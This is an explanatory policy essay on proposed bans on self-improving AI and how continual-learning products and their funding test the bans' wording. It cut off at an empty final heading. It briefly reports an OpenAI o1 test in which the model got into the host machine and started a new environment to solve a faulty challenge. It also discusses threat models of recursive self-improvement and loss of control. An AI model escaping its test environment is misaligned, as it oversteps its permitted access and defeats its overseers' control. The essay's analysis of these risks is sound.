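# How advocates of bans on self-improving AI respond to industry investment in continual learning

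## Bans on self-improving AI and the kinds of learning they could cover

Bans on self-improving AI are proposed laws and international agreements that would prohibit AI systems from improving themselves or developing other AI systems. Supporters want to prevent recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. They expect that this loop, once it runs without people, would lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks and that nobody yet knows how to control.

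"Self-improving" can also describe an office program that gets better at its job by doing it, and AI companies are investing in such products. The industry calls this continual learning, which means that the program keeps learning after release and retains what it learns from one session to the next. Whether a ban on runaway self-improvement would also forbid these products depends on its wording and on what changes inside the product when it learns.

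### The advocates and the loss of control they fear

ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts legislation and lobbies lawmakers in Britain and the United States. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, has worked for about two decades on how to control machines smarter than people. PauseAI, a grassroots movement that began in 2023, calls for an international pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause. These groups' aims differ. In *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to AI that matches people in every area, while developers continue to build AI tools.

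They share an account of how people would lose control of AI. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted to the White House office that was gathering views for an AI action plan, predicted that companies would hand AI research to AI systems once those systems could do it, with human researchers "rapidly losing relevance". After that, in ControlAI's view, no country or company would control what came next. *The Problem*, by MIRI's staff, gives a reason why progress would not stop at a human level. A developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the size of the human brain is limited by the birth canal.

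People outside the campaigns also worry about self-improving AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that in 2024 international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested a red line that no AI system should improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and help. The paper concedes that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, also call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and say they would rather build AI that does research alongside people.

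It is unclear how likely the loop is. IFP, a US policy think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found that its risks and how far it would speed up AI capabilities are much less well understood. The legal scholar Peter Salib is more sceptical. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), he argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people do. His argument applies to systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. It is little reassurance if a company runs the improvement as a scheduled job, which is how a continual-learning product could well work.

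### The 2024 plan and its four conditions

ControlAI gave the demand a detailed form in October 2024, when Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, laid out a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. National laws would come first, then international institutions to stop those laws collapsing under rivalry between states, and finally a science of intelligence good enough to build powerful AI under human control. The national laws would enforce four conditions:

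1. No AIs improving AIs.
2. No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
3. No unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose dangerous capabilities the developer cannot predict and limit in advance.
4. A limit on general intelligence, so that no system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director and the plan's lead author, explained these in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. His example of a breakout was OpenAI's o1 model. When testers gave o1 a faulty security challenge, it gained access to the machine hosting the test and started a fresh environment where it could solve the challenge. His example of a bounded system was AlphaFold, which only predicts the structure of proteins. He thought general systems could also pass the third condition if a developer could show, say, that the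 training data contained no chemistry.

The first condition protects the other three because, Miotti argued, an AI that can improve itself or other AIs could soon break out of any limits a government sets. The plan's text also aims to keep feedback loops "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans", and to stop a determined group from using AI to get past the safety limits on AI development. Speed was therefore part of the idea from the start. The futurist David Wood (2024) listed the plan's headlines in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* and described the first condition as a prohibition on AIs that improve other AIs "(at machine speed)".

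What the condition forbids is for an AI to have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Writing trivial functions is not a major role, and neither is letting GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typos. A language model that trains itself by optimising its own parameters does have one. On the podcast Miotti gave as the clear case GPT-4 helping considerably with the development of GPT-5. Software that transcribes a meeting of AI developers is clearly fine. In between, he said, lies a spectrum: asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve the company's systems, he left such edge cases to courts and discussion. (At least one early critic thought the boundary would prove either unworkably strict or too weak to matter.)

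He also left AI-assisted chip design outside the rule. This gap is bigger than it sounds because Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip design as a separate feedback loop, alongside software and chip production. The 2024 condition is aimed at the software loop.

ControlAI coined the term "found systems" to exclude ordinary programs. People write normal software line by line, whereas a mathematical search finds the inner workings of a modern AI model, and its makers cannot read the result. The condition applies to found systems that improve other found systems. This excludes a great deal of software but very little of what people now mean by AI, since every large language model is a found system, as is every product built around one.

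Five months later, in its March 2025 submission, ControlAI dropped the "major role" wording. The new rule reads "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", with particular concern for those that people did not write directly. Elsewhere, the submission prohibits "autonomous self-improvement". These rules differ considerably in scope. ControlAI has since shifted its emphasis to superintelligence itself and its precursors (things needed to build it that also have ordinary uses), first in *The Direct Institutional Plan* and then in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, as Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

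### Weights, training and inference

A language model computes its answers with a very large collection of numbers, the weights. Training sets them. The model predicts the next word of a text, the training program measures the error, and then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In symbols, each step replaces the weights w with

w − η∇L(w)

where L is the error, ∇L records how the error responds to each weight, and η is a small step size. After an enormous number of such steps the weights encode grammar, facts, some arithmetic, and a good deal that nobody has identified. This is the search that "found" refers to.

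During inference, when someone uses a trained model, the weights process the input to produce an answer but do not change. Companies usually freeze the weights at release, but a product's behaviour can still change afterwards in several ways, some of which go much deeper than others.

### One office assistant, six kinds of change

Suppose a firm that sells building supplies uses an assistant built on a language model to handle purchase orders. The assistant's training data didn't include the facts that the firm requires a second signature on any order above £5,000, that two suppliers insist on their own forms, and that the accounts close on the 25th of the month.

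A narrow reading of "self-improvement" covers AI systems that do a major part of the work of developing AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a definition of this type, in which a system improves its own architecture, training process or code, becomes meaningfully more capable, and uses the improved version to make further improvements. A broad reading covers any lasting gain in performance that an AI system brings about in itself or in another. This reading is defensible, since *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a taxonomy of the subject, lists learning as a type of self-improvement alongside rewriting code, and treats the recursive kind separately. Miotti's examples come from AI companies, so how either reading applies to a building supplier has to be inferred.

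| Change after release | Where the lesson is stored | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context within a session | The current conversation | Not covered | Not covered |
| Persistent memory | Notes kept between sessions | Not covered | Covered |
| Edits to surrounding software | Instructions, scripts and tools | Not covered if minor | Covered |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Disputable if the assistant trains itself | Covered if automated |
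| Update to the main weights | The model itself | Depends on who runs it and what it improves | Covered |
| Research on successors | A new model | Covered | Covered |

If a clerk pastes a procedures manual into a conversation with an AI assistant, the assistant can ask for a second signature on a £6,000 order, as the manual requires. This is inference with a longer input. When the session ends, the assistant no longer has the manual, and the next clerk has to paste it again. A ban that covered this would forbid people from giving an AI instructions.

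Suppose the assistant can keep notes. It writes "orders over £5,000: two signatures" in a file, and the software loads that file at the start of each session. This is persistent memory, and it does not change the model's weights. A narrow reading of a ban would not cover it. A broad reading would, because the assistant has made a lasting improvement to its own performance without anyone's help. Wording can easily shift from one reading to the other. The Institute for Security and Technology defines its subject by architecture, training and code, yet it also plans monitoring for "systems that can modify their own behavior", which describes an assistant that keeps notes.

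Next the assistant writes a short script that checks every total against the £5,000 limit, and changes its standing instructions so that the script runs before it answers. This improves the product without changing the model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's AI Act makes this distinction explicit by treating the model, at its core a set of weights, as one component of an AI system. ControlAI's 2025 rule refers to AI systems, so it would cover the script if "system" is read in the European sense. The 2024 plan would presumably allow the script as a trivial function. But with the same permission to edit, the assistant could rewrite how it plans and checks any long task, which is much closer to AI development. Forethought's definition of the software loop includes improvements to a model after training and better ways to use computing power while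 it runs.

An adapter is the first change in the series that involves training. Clerks correct the assistant's mistakes during the day, and at night a short training run fits a small set of added weights to the corrections, leaving the main model unchanged. In one common method, engineers keep a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million) fixed and train two strips of 4,096 by 8, whose product they add to the grid. The strips contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many as the grid. Removing them restores the original assistant.

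Under the 2024 text, at least, it matters who runs the training. If an engineer picks the corrections and starts the run, a person is improving an AI, which Miotti expressly wanted to leave alone. If the assistant picks its own examples, grades its own answers and starts the run itself, then a language model is training itself by optimising parameters, which the plan explicitly prohibits. The two resulting adapters could be identical. A reader who goes by the plan's purpose would allow both, since neither helps anyone build AI. A broad reading would prohibit the second, and probably also the first once the nightly job runs without an engineer. The licensing scheme in ControlAI's 2025 submission offers another way to handle the case. Modified models must still meet safety rules, but approval is automatic where the new application closely resembles a licensed one and brings no significant gain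 in capability.

Updating the main weights is continual learning in the strict sense. The £5,000 rule is now stored in the same weights as French grammar and the Python programming language, so the firm can undo the lesson only by restoring a saved copy. The update may also make the assistant better or worse at unrelated tasks. A broad ban would clearly cover this kind of learning. Under a narrow one, the answer again depends on who runs the training, and also on what the update improved. A model that has learned a supplier's form has done no AI research, but one that has become a markedly better programmer is harder to exempt. Even if a learning product passes the rule on self-improvement, it could fail the condition against unbounded AIs. If a developer must show before deployment what a system cannot do, that demonstration applies to the weights at release, and the assistant will have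 different weights by the following month.

The last change happens at the company that makes the assistant, which uses copies of the model to develop the next version. The copies read the records from thousands of offices, find where the assistant learned slowly, propose a better learning method, write the training code and run the experiments. The new assistant learns the building supplier's procedures in a day, where the old one took a month. Both readings cover this, and it is almost exactly Miotti's GPT-4 and GPT-5 case. The human approval in the scientists' red line would also be hardest to maintain here. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* observes that the first company to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage, so companies have major incentives to remove people from the process.

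### Learning a job and learning to build AI

Knowing a firm's rules on second signatures does not help anyone build a better AI. This kind of learning is also limited, because a firm has only so many procedures. The campaigners fear a process without that limit, in which each gain makes the next one easier. A ban could in principle cover that process and still allow an assistant to learn a firm's procedures.

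The first kind of learning can still contribute to the second, however, most directly when the same assistant is used at an AI company. There it learns how to repair a failed training run, which experiments tend to waste money, and how the senior engineers choose their data. It is still learning a firm's way of working through the same mechanism, as its makers intended, but at this firm the work is building AI.

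Updating a model's main weights to improve its office work could also make it better at AI engineering, because both require writing scripts, planning over several days and catching one's own errors. The update could equally weaken these skills, since training on a narrow task often damages a model's other abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A developer that collects corrections from thousands of customers also gains training material for its next model and learns something about which learning methods work. An adapter that never leaves the building supplier contributes to none of this, but pooled updates to a shared model might contribute a good deal.

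How much is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Drafters of a ban face a more immediate problem. A rule that classifies products by how they learn, such as one that permits notes and adapters but forbids changes to the main weights, treats the building supplier and the AI company the same way. To distinguish them, the rule would have to depend on what the assistant is learning to do or how capable it has become.

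## How investment in continual learning puts pressure on the bans

In 2025 and 2026, the large AI laboratories worked on products that learn on the job, and investors put more than a quarter of a billion dollars into start-ups that promise to build them. Some of these start-ups already have paying customers. This makes the wording of a ban matter more to ordinary businesses. But much of what the industry sells as learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the sums overstate how many products a ban on changing weights would affect.

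### Research at the large laboratories

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes two designs published by Google. Titans, from December 2024, runs a small memory module beside the main model. The module changes its own weights whenever it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays unchanged. Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates a model's layers at different speeds, so that fast layers absorb new information immediately and slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier.

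Google's test model for this idea, Hope, beat standard designs on language benchmarks, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. It was tiny by commercial standards, with at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Google did not test whether Hope could learn new skills in real settings, which is what a business would pay for.

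Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution during 2026. According to The Information, Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said in October 2025 that the company's models were essentially in constant training and that people should "stop talking about training versus inference". He may only have meant that OpenAI no longer stops training at a set point, not that its models learn from their users. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that, as of December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

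### Products that change weights and products that keep notes

Narrower products do change their weights after release. The coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, as Wilf-Townsend notes. The start-up Trajectory wants to bring this practice to other industries. Its customers connect an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) to their own software and collect the model's failures. For Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, a failure is a conversation the AI had to hand over to a person. Trajectory's system periodically retrains the model on these cases, as Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) explains.

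Askhoma's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* notes that Trajectory's models update once a week and stay the same in between, so critics could say that this is not true continual learning. A ban on models whose weights change after release would still cover them. Investors valued the 18-person company at $300 million in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*.

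Many other products keep notes. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code writes down their preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. RELAI (2026) advertises a "verifiable continual learning platform" that makes fixes to prompts, memory, tools, workflows and code. RELAI reports that this raised one financial-services assistant's test score from 39 to 80 per cent. The German start-up kausable avoids weight updates by design. It trains a model once, and the model then learns new tasks from a handful of examples, according to Tech.eu's *kausable raises €12M to rethink how AI learns* (2026).

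A report in The Information warned about "fake" continual learning. Suzuki Shoten's *The Reality of 'Continual Learning'*, a blog post that summarises the report, says that most start-ups advertising the feature offer workarounds, such as storing a user's preferences outside the model and looking them up later. A broadly worded ban would cover even these products.

It is harder to say whether a ban on weight changes would cover Noeri. Two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, founded the company, which raised $110 million in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). At its launch, Noeri explained that its AI studies a customer's work and then changes the instructions, the tools, the choice of model for each step and, "where it pays off", the weights. The ban might therefore cover one customer's system but not another's.

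Some companies have said little about what will change inside their products. NeoCognition (2026) promises assistants that become experts through a "novel learning mechanism". Adaption Labs wants systems that adapt continuously without costly retraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raises $50M to build AI that learns continuously* (2026).

| Company | Funding reported in 2026 | What changes after release | Source |
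|---|---|---|---|
| Noeri | $110 million | Instructions, tools, sometimes weights | Noeri |
| Trajectory | $15 million, then $45 million | Weights, at intervals | Infobae; UA.News |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Unclear | TBPN Digest |
| NeoCognition | $40 million | Unclear | NeoCognition |
| kausable | €12 million | Not the weights | Tech.eu |
| RELAI | $6.9 million | Prompts, memory, tools, code | RELAI |

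These rounds total about $267 million plus kausable's €12 million. Discovery Loop, which has a different purpose, has raised more than four times as much. The company, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, closed a $1.2 billion round, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*. It says it has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents worked on improving its models and infrastructure. Because this is AI improving AI, it would probably fall under even a narrow ban, and an exception for office assistants would not help the company or its investors.

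### Patel's predictions about the market

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel sets out why companies would want models that learn from use. He first explains why he thinks notes are not enough, using the example of a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each student plays once and passes written advice to the next. However long the queue gets, nobody will play well on the first try, because the skill has to build up in the player or, for a model, in the weights.

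The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, by contrast, suggests that long inputs and good retrieval may be enough without changing a model's weights, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. It allows, though, that notes may only recombine what a model can already represent. Another post, *When Memories Get Good*, expects learning through notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. If notes are enough, companies could tolerate a ban on changing weights after release, but if Patel is right, the ban would take away the product they most want to sell.

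Patel predicts that continual learning will make it harder for customers to switch providers. A programmer today can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. Replacing a model that has spent months learning a firm's business would be more like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the provider could charge more. Patel also expects models to improve with use, so that the company with the best model attracts the hardest work, learns from it and extends its lead. Laboratories might subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, or withhold their best models from those who refuse.

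A laboratory would then put itself at a disadvantage by holding back its strongest model. Patel's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company used internally from February 2026 and released in June. With continual learning, that delay would have lost Anthropic four months of lessons, perhaps to a rival that released a worse model earlier.

These are predictions about a technology that does not yet work at that scale, and some products on the market in 2026 are evidence against the prediction about lock-in. Trajectory retrains open models. Noeri lets its customers keep the models they develop, subject to other companies' licences. BetaKit's *Backboard.io claims its AI has a better memory than yours* reports that Backboard.io sells a memory that users can take from one provider's model to another's. But that memory is portable because it is stored outside the model, and what a model has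 learned in its weights does not generally transfer to a different model. The prediction about early release also depends on fewer conditions than the one about lock-in, since it requires only competition and a model that improves with use.

Patel's estimate of computing costs suggests that the first customers for private versions of a model would be large employers. A provider runs a model efficiently when it uses the same weights to answer thousands of requests at once (over 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3, by his estimate). A large employer could generate that much traffic for a private version, whereas one person's private version might use over 100 times as much computing power per answer. This reasoning holds only if adapters cannot store what the model needs to learn. In that case, the businesses with the most to lose from a ban would be large ones, which also tend to have lobbyists.

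### Companies with a reason to oppose a ban

A ban passed after these products are in use would take something away from customers as well as disappoint investors. UA.News reports that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Rogo, which makes it for financial analysts, already use Trajectory to retrain models. Nvidia is a customer of Trajectory and an investor in both Trajectory and Noeri. It's reasonable to expect such companies to resist a law that forbids what they sell or have bought, but this is an inference from their interests, and the funding rounds are not evidence of lobbying.

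How hard these companies would resist a ban depends on its wording. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's founders acknowledge that their method resembles recursive self-improvement but insist that human control makes it much safer. One of them, Michael Elabd, has said that fully autonomous self-improvement could have unpredictable or dangerous consequences. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* goes further and presents the company's many specialised AIs as the alternative to "a single superintelligence, owned by a few". Companies that talk like this could support a ban on superintelligence, or at least not oppose it, if it didn't cover their own products. They would have good reason to ask for an exception for systems whose changes are approved by a person.

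Discovery Loop would be harder to exempt, because a ban that let AI agents improve the company's own models in thousands of automated cycles would probably not prevent what the campaigners fear.

### Ordinary products that fit the wording

Under ControlAI's 2025 rule, AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Noeri's product does almost exactly that. Its website offers customers "Your self-improvement loop, running in production", and the loop can refine the assistants a firm already uses, build tools for them and upgrade their models. An official who applied the rule literally would have to prohibit a product that a company may be using to process paperwork more cheaply.

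Noeri sends every change to a person for approval, much as programmers review each other's code. That would probably keep it outside ControlAI's separate prohibition on "autonomous self-improvement", as long as the reviewers understand what they approve. But if the system proposes dozens of changes a day and nearly all of them work, reviewers may well stop reading closely. The scientists' red line also relies on human approval, so it has the same weakness.

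Bad drafting only partly explains the overlap. Noeri says that the machinery that improves an office workflow also lets its AI form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results. The company means research on molecules, proteins and complex technical systems, but AI researchers also form hypotheses and run experiments. How well the machinery works is unclear. Choi says that a small specialised system outperformed GPT-5 on one microbiology and immunology group's tasks, but Inc. Russia points out that the company has published no independent comparisons or revenue figures. Noeri's ambitions complicate the case for exempting it as a harmless office product, though advocates who want to ban it have little evidence that it can achieve them.

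### Safety checks without a fixed moment

Several proposed safeguards, including ControlAI's condition against unbounded AI, depend on someone examining the finished model between training and release. Patel asks how useful such a check would be if the main model changes every day in response to millions of working sessions.

Wilf-Townsend finds the same weakness in existing laws. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both single out some models by the computing power used to train them, as a rough measure of their capability. That measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities while in use. Similarly, an audit may find that a model is no help in building a biological weapon, but that finding may no longer hold after a pharmaceutical company has worked with the model for some time.

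Continual learning also makes responsibility harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent causes the harm unintentionally and understands the model least of the three. Regulators usually look to the laboratories because the laboratories both understand the technology and control it. Continual learning would pass some of that control to people who lack that understanding. It would also weaken rules that govern companies instead of individual models, if the important changes happen after the developer has finished its work.

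Before her company launched, Choi herself said at Davos in January 2026 that when models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer. Some customers may be wary of such models for the same reason. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that static weights let people trust a model to work today as it did yesterday.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), argue that a system can drift from the behaviour testers saw at release even without changes to its weights, if it accumulates text within a session or keeps notes between sessions. Its safeguards may erode, or improvement at one task may carry over to an apparently unrelated one. They propose putting a system through long simulated use and pausing its learning at intervals to measure what it can do and how it tends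 to behave. Monitors trained on the results would then forecast how released copies will develop.

They see two ways that simulation could fail to predict a system's behaviour. Small differences in what the system experiences might grow exponentially, as in the weather, until no forecast holds. Or systems might settle into several distinct patterns of behaviour, some of which the simulation never reached. A single demonstration can prove that one of these problems exists, but proving that neither does is much harder. Under a ban that permits learning within limits, a developer who must show that its product will stay within them has to supply the harder proof.

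Continual learning weakens the parts of a ban that license or exempt a system based on what it could do when last tested, because the system may have changed since. A rule against using AI to develop better AI doesn't depend on a release date, since an inspector could in principle check what a company's systems are doing on any day.

### Whether to write the rules now

Patel concludes that governments should not lock in safety rules yet. He argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, and that a law written around today's models could entrench an outdated and perhaps counterproductive approach. If governments want to evaluate models, he would prefer regular inspections to a single check before release.

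Wilf-Townsend starts from much the same difficulties as Patel but is less inclined to wait. He wants legislators to consider continual learning while they write their rules, and he mentions continuous monitoring, closer attention to users, and rules on how developers let their models change. Each has drawbacks, and monitoring individual users' models would raise serious privacy concerns. He also warns against building policy on the hope that the technology will never get that good. He draws the better conclusion from the evidence they share. Patel makes a strong case against laws built around a model's release, but a government could now adopt the regular inspections he suggests.

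An advocate of a ban could also use Patel's predictions against him. If customers become dependent on models that have learned their business, each year of delay increases the number of firms a ban would hurt. Legislators who wait for the technology to settle may also face an established industry with more revenue to protect and more money to spend on opposing a ban. Trajectory's second funding round came about six months after its first and was three times as large. This reply is an inference from the campaigns' wider case for acting early, and it supports early action more than it supports broad wording. A law that covered every assistant that keeps notes would create much of the opposition that acting early was meant to avoid.

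The campaigns' own texts deal with parts of the problem. ControlAI's 2024 plan, which predates all the funding rounds above, already covers language models that train themselves. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute is one of 13 co-authors on the paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which discusses continual learning by name. They assume that such systems will exist and recommend that developers design them so that evaluators can test them, with circuit-breakers that pause the learning or roll it back. Uuk's co-authorship does not commit the institute to that view, although the view is consistent with Aguirre's wish to keep building AI tools.

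## Allowing learning within fixed bounds

Advocates who accept that learning products will exist could offer the industry a ban that lets models keep learning after release, but only within limits fixed beforehand. ControlAI's 2025 licensing scheme includes part of this idea, since it automatically approves minor modifications, but it gives no procedure for a model that changes every night. Anyone who wants one has to piece it together from EU product law and from how the products work.

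### From declaration to new permission

The building supplier's purchase-order assistant would go through four steps.

1. The developer declares what may change. The assistant will learn the firm's ordering procedures from clerks' corrections, a nightly training run will store the lessons in an adapter of a stated size, and scores on unrelated tests, such as programming, will stay within a stated range.
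2. A regulator examines the declaration, tests copies of the assistant after several months' worth of simulated corrections, and approves the limits or sends them back.
3. Updates inside the limits go ahead without further permission. The developer logs them and repeats the tests.
4. If the firm wants something else, say an assistant that also writes its stock-control software, that learning waits until the regulator has approved a new declaration.

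The regulator does most of its work once, which keeps the scheme affordable but makes the wording of the declaration very important. A declaration as broad as "The assistant will learn office tasks" permits nearly anything, while one that lists every form requires the developer to go back to the regulator whenever a supplier redesigns a form. The developer writes the declaration and knows the product better than the official who reads it, so declarations will probably be too broad more often than too narrow.

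### Two EU rules on changes after release

The EU's AI Act already has a procedure of this kind for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Before release, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

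Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, however, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which helps courts interpret the article, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at the time. (The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar change plans for adaptive medical devices.)

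The exception is largely untested because the high-risk duties will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates its likely weak points. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one example, a retailer ranks job applicants with a system that it periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this counts as routine depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment, so providers have a "strategic choice" about how broadly to write it.

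CERRE wants official guidance that lists which changes do and do not count, with numerical thresholds where feasible. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that companies that began applying the Act early also complain that the definition is vague. An earlier draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, covered "a series of modifications" as well as a single one, which would have helped against small updates that add up.

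The Act's definition of performance is also unsuitable for a ban on self-improvement, because it covers only a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An assistant approved for ranking applicants could become much better at writing AI training code while its rankings stayed as accurate and fair as before, and the provider would apparently need no new assessment. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems generally have no initial assessment to compare against. Advocates could borrow the EU's procedure, but they would have to write their own test. They would probably also want someone other than the developer to apply it, since Article 3(23) refers to an assessment that the provider carries out.

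The other EU rule concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and relies on computing power. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for the rest.

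This is a very high threshold. For a given model, training compute is typically proportional to the amount of training data, so a third of the original compute means roughly a third of the original data. If the model learned from 15 trillion fragments of text, the building supplier would have to provide about 5 trillion more, which is far more than any firm's purchase orders contain. The Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) should create no provider duties, and that the guidelines are not legally binding. A company that crosses the threshold has to document its changes. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the company also takes on risk duties, but in neither case does it need anyone's permission.

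The threshold does not apply to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the first large training run as part of the same model's life, so a laboratory could update its main weights every day for years without creating a new model. If the model posed systemic risk, the laboratory would have to keep assessing and reducing that risk, which is a useful duty but does not limit what the model may learn. The Commission also suggests that control over the weights may decide who counts as the modifier. Much continual learning sold as an online service could therefore escape the threshold, because the laboratory keeps the weights on its own computers.

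### Limits on subject, storage and access

EU law lets the provider choose what it declares. A ban would probably have to set the limits itself, and most of the possible limits come from how learning products work, not from the campaigns' proposals.

A limit on subject area would let the assistant learn purchasing but not, for instance, AI research. This would stop a developer from deliberately training an office product to build models. To check compliance, an inspector could read a sample of the training examples and compare the assistant's scores on tests unrelated to purchasing before and after a month of learning. The limit fails where office skills carry over to AI engineering. It also fails at an AI company, where "the firm's procedures" include how to train a model.

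If the law permits only adapters, the main weights stay as they were when the regulator tested them, and the developer can remove what a customer's assistant has learned. This limit is the easiest to inspect, because a standard program can reduce the file of main weights to a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. An inspector who has access to the file only has to compare its fingerprint with the one taken at release. Wilf-Townsend asks whether individual versions of a model will be stored on AI companies' servers or on users' own machines, and inspecting users' machines would be far harder.

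An adapter's size is also a poor guide to its effect, since a small one can bring out an ability that the main model had but rarely used. Learning can also move outside the adapter. CERRE lists changes outside the model that may alter a system's risks, including new tools, new data sources and revised instructions that unlock new capabilities. A rule about adapters would miss all of these unless it also covered notes and scripts.

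Under a rule against pooling, the developer could not combine customers' adapters, train a shared model on their corrections, or transfer one customer's lessons to another. To check compliance, an inspector would trace where the records and adapters go and which files the developer uses for training. The inspector could also add an invented supplier with an odd ordering rule to one customer's corrections, and later ask the other customers' assistants about that supplier. If any of them gives the rule, information has leaked between customers.

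Lessons can still spread without the data. An engineer who reads a thousand failure reports may think of a better learning method, and a planted supplier would not reveal that. A single customer with 300,000 employees may also be a large enough pool.

Denying the assistant access to training code would stop it from changing how it learns. A commenter on the forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* distinguishes a "utility loop", which makes a model better at a role people chose, from an "intelligence loop", which searches for better model designs. Restricting access to training code would obstruct the intelligence loop while still permitting the utility loop. An inspector could read the assistant's permissions, then instruct it to alter its own training job and see whether the software blocks the attempt.

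The rule would have to bar the assistant from starting any training run, because a capable assistant with access to enough chips could write its own training program. Even then, it would have some indirect influence over what it learns, since the questions it asks clerks affect the corrections it later learns from. Still, this limit separates the two firms better than any of the others, because the building supplier would lose nothing, while an AI company that uses the assistant for research would lose most of what it wanted.

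A duty to restore an earlier version of the assistant limits how long a bad lesson lasts without preventing any learning. The inspector checks compliance by picking a date, ordering the developer to restore the assistant as it was then, and repeating that day's tests. The developer has to restore notes and scripts along with weights, or the lesson may return. Restoration fails if nobody notices the problem, and it cannot undo what the assistant did in the meantime. If the assistant spent March helping to design a better model, returning it to its February state leaves the better model in place. Customers may also resist, since they would lose the useful lessons with the harmful one.

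### Human approval as the limit

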